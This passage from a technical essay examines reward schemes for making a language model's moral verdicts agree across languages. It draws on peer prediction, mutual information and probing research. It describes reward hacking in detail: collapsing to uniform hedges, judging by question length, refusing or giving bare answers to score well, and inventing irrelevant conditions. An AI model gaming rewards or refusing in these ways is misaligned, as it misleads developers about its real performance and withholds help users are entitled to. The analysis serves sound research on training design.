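Answers to the same question match 70% of the time and answers to different questions match about 35% of the time, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.346. If the model hedges wherever it used to say "permissible", those rates rise to 90% and 50.5% and the score rises to 0.395, so the term meant to discourage hedging rewards the model for giving up one of its two verdicts.

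Merging is a realistic worry, at least for human graders. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, covering 104 grading questions. The condition under which merging never increases the reward held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

Their own scheme, Correlated Agreement, gives a score of 1 to any pair of answers that occurs together more often than expected by chance, even if the answers differ. In the example, an English "permissible" and a Hindi hedge would count as a match. The model then scores 0.395 whether or not it merges the two answers, which removes the incentive to merge them but adds none to keep them apart. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) groups output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and Correlated Agreement into one family of schemes whose scores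 are averages of simple comparisons between answers.

A determinant does penalize merging. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, arranges the shares in a square table like the one above, with $C$ rows and columns for $C$ possible answers, and defines

$$\mathrm{DMI}(X;Y) = |\det \mathbf{U}_{X,Y}|$$

where $\mathbf{U}_{X,Y}$ is the table, $X$ is the answer in one language and $Y$ the answer in the other. With two possible answers, the determinant is the product of the two matching shares minus the product of the two mismatching ones. It is 0 whenever the answers in the two languages are unrelated, which includes the case where they never change. For the table above, it is about 0.005, on a scale whose maximum for three answers is 0.037. After the merger, the row and column for "permissible" contain only zeros, and the determinant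 is 0.

To turn this into a payment, Kong splits the questions into two sets, tabulates the pairs of answers in each as a matrix of counts, and multiplies the two matrices' determinants. The average payment is proportional to the square of the true DMI. Each set needs at least $C$ questions, so with three possible answers, six questions in total are enough in principle, though the score would be very noisy.

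The determinant is also 0 when a model has a good reason never to use one of the listed answers. A model that gave the right verdict on 100 clear-cut questions would score 0 if "it depends" were also a listed answer. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide in advance which questions warrant a hedge and include some of them.

### Mutual information between question and answer

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why schemes like these work. Their framework pays each person according to the mutual information between that person's reports and someone else's, which measures how much one learns about one set of reports by seeing the other. Discarding or scrambling what one observed can't raise mutual information, so a person who always gives the same report, or replaces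 some reports with a coin toss, can't earn more than by reporting honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is a special case of this framework.

A developer can apply the same measure to the questions and the answers themselves:

$$I(Q;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid Q)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the model's answers pooled over all questions. $H(A \mid Q)$ is the entropy of its repeated answers to a single question, averaged over the questions. The mutual information is the first minus the second. On the balanced test, a model that always gives the right verdict has an $H(A)$ of 0.69 and an $H(A \mid Q)$ of 0, so its mutual information is 0.69. Both terms are 0.69 for a coin-tossing model and 0 for a collapsed model, so the mutual information is 0 in both cases.

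The log-share reward that Elhady and colleagues used is closely related to the mutual information between questions and answers. Averaged over questions, it equals $-H(A \mid Q)$ when the samples from all languages are pooled. Adding a bonus of $H(A)$ for variety across questions would make it exactly the mutual information. For a single answer, this means replacing the logarithm of its share on that question with the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the answer's share over all questions.

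$H(A)$ is largest when every answer is equally common, so the bonus pushes the model towards an even mix of answers even if most of the acts in the training set are wrong. A similar bonus failed to keep Ding's small network accurate.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the answers mean. A model that called every wrong act "permissible" and every permissible act "wrong" would get the maximum score. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in certain settings, a truthful scheme with no prior knowledge of how reports are distributed can't reward honesty more than such a consistent swap. People would have to coordinate to swap their answers and would gain nothing by it. A language model is also unlikely to swap all its answers, because training starts from its existing use of the words, but a partial error shared by all languages is quite possible.

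### Ruling out 0.5 and the constant label

Two methods from machine learning face the same problem in a different form. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, leaves the model's answers alone. It trains a small classifier, or probe, to read a verdict from the model's internal activations. The model processes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and the probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimizes

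$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to everything, the equivalent of a uniform hedge. The second term, the confidence term, gives that probe a penalty of 0.25 per question, compared with 0.01 for a probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.1.

Neither term prevents the probe from marking every "yes" true and every "no" false, which gives a loss of 0. To guard against this, Burns and colleagues normalize the activations for the "yes" and "no" versions separately, which removes the average difference between them. This safeguard against a constant verdict is separate from the one against a constant hedge.

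*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for labels for a set of unlabeled examples. It prefers labels with high mutual predictability, meaning that the model can predict each label well from the other examples and their labels. This criterion alone would favor giving every example the same label, because a constant label is very easy to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore also penalize logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct.

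This works because every available label commits to an answer. If "it depends" were allowed, a model could give that label to every example, and the labels would be perfectly predictable without contradicting one another. A developer who wanted to use the method on moral questions would have to exclude "it depends", which would leave the model no way to mark a question as open.

### When answers follow the wrong feature

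All these terms reward answers that vary with the question, but none of them checks which features of the question the answers depend on. Suppose half the questions in the balanced test are long and half are short, regardless of who was in the wrong, and a model calls the act wrong whenever the question is long. A long English question is usually still long in Hindi, so the model's answers match across languages.

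| How the model answers the balanced test | Agreement on the same question minus agreement on different ones | Mutual information between question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usually follows the facts, with independent errors in about 11% of answers | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always follows the facts | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "Wrong" if the question is long, "permissible" if it is short | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
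| Always "it depends" | 0 | 0 |

The length-based rule beats the imperfect but sensible model on both measures. It would also get the highest possible determinant for two answers.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is unavoidable. Students grading essays can base their grades on length, formatting and the number of grammatical errors, which they can see at a glance. If grades based on length follow the same statistical pattern as grades based on quality would, a scheme that uses only the grades must reward both equally. Since careful reading takes effort, every student is then better off grading by length. The proof covers any scheme that relies on reports alone and doesn't require knowing the distribution of honest grades.

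The result concerns people who choose their strategies, whereas training reinforces whatever behavior already gets slightly more reward. But a model may well learn a superficial feature more easily than the moral facts of a story. Contested questions seem especially vulnerable because the facts support both verdicts, so even a weak irrelevant feature could decide the answer. Length is the simplest candidate, but the model might also call an act wrong whenever the story mentions money or the narrator is the one complaining.

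Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) make the same point about contrast-consistent search in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They prove that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by using any yes-or-no feature of the question. Under the length rule, for example, the probe assigns 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for a long question, and the reverse for a short one. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words at random to the texts a model was reading, the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the answer.

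Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offered a partial answer in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Before training the probe, they sort the activations into clusters and normalize each cluster separately, which removes conspicuous features such as the presence of an added word. This made the probes much better at finding the intended answer. They say the method doesn't separate what a model knows from what it represents someone else as believing. On moral questions, a probe could therefore find the opinion of a character in the story instead of the model's own judgment.

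Under the scheme of Shnayder and colleagues, a model can't benefit from basing its answers on an easily detected feature of the text if the highest score available that way is lower than the score for honest answers. A developer can lower the score available from a feature by making sure that the feature doesn't survive translation. For example, if a program adds harmless padding to the English version of some questions and the Hindi version of others, a question that is long in one language may be short in the other, and a model that judges by length will start to contradict itself. This works only for features that the developer has thought of, and it can't remove features of the story itself, such as the narrator's sex, which appear in every faithful translation.

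Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of answers against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. In their model, honesty becomes the best strategy with fewer checks if students get a fixed payment for unchecked essays than if they are paid for agreeing with each other. Rewarding agreement gives each student a reason to use the same shortcut as the others, which the checks must then overcome. If this carries over to training, a developer with a few trusted verdicts might do better to use only those than to also reward agreement on the remaining questions. But that would give up the consistency the developer wanted, and nobody has tested the comparison on a language model.

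### Penalizing hedges and short answers directly

A simpler option is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every hedge or refusal. In the pool with 40% hedges and 30% of each verdict, a penalty above 0.10 makes a verdict score higher than a hedge under mean pairwise agreement. If hedges have reached 90% and each verdict has fallen to 5%, the penalty has to exceed 0.85, so a penalty that is large enough early in training can be too small later.

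The best available evidence on penalties of this kind comes from factual questions in a single language. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to write long answers without factual errors. A judge model split each response into claims and gave it 1 point if all of them were supported and 0 otherwise. The judge deducted up to 0.2 points if the response gave no more than the bare answer.

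The scoring still favors short answers. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A rich answer with ten claims scores 0.60 on average. A bare answer with two claims scores 0.90 minus the 0.20 deduction, or 0.70.

The models became briefer. On one benchmark, the version of Qwen3-4B that was judged on a summary of its reasoning went from 16.6 claims per answer to 8.0, while the share of correct claims rose from 29% to 76%. The trained Qwen3-4B models also refused about 30% of the questions on that benchmark. The researchers counted an answer with no claims as correct, so some of the improvement in whole-answer accuracy must come from refusals. They describe very short or uninformative answers as a common form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designer wanted.

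They tried two other rewards for detail. One gave a point if a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original model's longer answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The other based the reward on the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer. It made answers longer late in training, but on all three benchmarks it produced the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

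Moral questions would make a claim count even easier to satisfy. An answer about Daniel could describe what several ethical traditions say about promises, add a paragraph on the duty to help strangers, and conclude that people disagree. It would contain a dozen accurate claims and still hedge on the question about Daniel.

Wang and colleagues also observed that models learned to be cautious before they learned to be correct. On trivia questions, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose only slightly. Their reward gave 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so refusing was an easy way to raise reward early in training. If agreement training behaves similarly, a developer who waits for signs of collapse before adding a penalty may be too late.

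### Verdicts the question doesn't support

A penalty that removes hedging leaves the two verdicts about Daniel evenly split, and chance determines which one the agreement reward strengthens. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed could end with opposite verdicts, each given with complete confidence in every language, so users would have no sign that the question was open.

The subtler terms also reward certainty, including about Daniel. Mutual information is highest when the model never varies its answer to a given question. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search penalizes a probe for reporting 0.55 and 0.45, even when those are the right probabilities. If courts would decide a legal case either way about equally often, the same pressure turns an honest "this could go either way" into a prediction that is wrong about half the time.

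A uniform hedge is unhelpful, but a forced verdict can do more damage, because someone who reads "the landlord is liable" may go to court, while someone who reads "it depends" knows that the model hasn't settled the matter. When the facts are truly mixed or values truly conflict, a developer should probably accept some excess hedging rather than penalize it heavily enough to eliminate it.

### Giving credit for conditional answers

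The obvious compromise is to penalize only empty hedges and reward conditional answers the same way as verdicts. This removes the direct pressure to invent a verdict about Daniel.

A program can check such an answer without an answer key by supplying the missing facts, as in the earlier test for empty hedges. Suppose the model says that Daniel was wrong to stay if the stranger could wait safely, and right to stay if the stranger couldn't. Testing both versions in all four languages takes eight follow-up questions, and the model earns the credit if every verdict matches its conditional answer. A model that always says "wrong" fails four of the eight, and one that picks verdicts at random passes all eight about once in 256 attempts.

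A model could still fake the conditions in several ways:

- It could use a condition that restates the question, such as "if his reasons were good enough, he was right to stay". The program can't add this to the story as a fact, because deciding whether the reasons were good enough is the moral judgment that the user asked for.
- It could use an irrelevant condition. "If the car was blue, Daniel was wrong" passes the test as long as the model follows its own rule in the follow-up questions, and training would reward it for doing so.
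- It could find conditions for clear cases too. Asked about the landlord who keeps a deposit for no reason, it could reply that he was wrong unless the tenant had agreed to it. This sounds careful, but it introduces a doubt that the question had excluded.
- It could list a dozen conditions in the hope that one of them is relevant, much as rewarding the number of claims led to longer and less accurate answers.

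Comparing answers across questions would catch a model that attached the same condition to everything. It wouldn't catch a model that invented a different irrelevant detail for each story, such as a blue car. The test shows that the model keeps to its stated conditions, but a person still has to judge whether those conditions matter.

The spot checks that Gao and colleagues recommend would suit that judgment well. A reviewer who has no opinion about whether Daniel did wrong can still say that the stranger's safety is relevant and the color of the car isn't. People may agree about relevance more often than they agree about the verdict. The reviewer would also need some clear cases where a plain verdict is right and a conditional one earns less credit, because otherwise the model could earn credit by attaching a condition to every answer.
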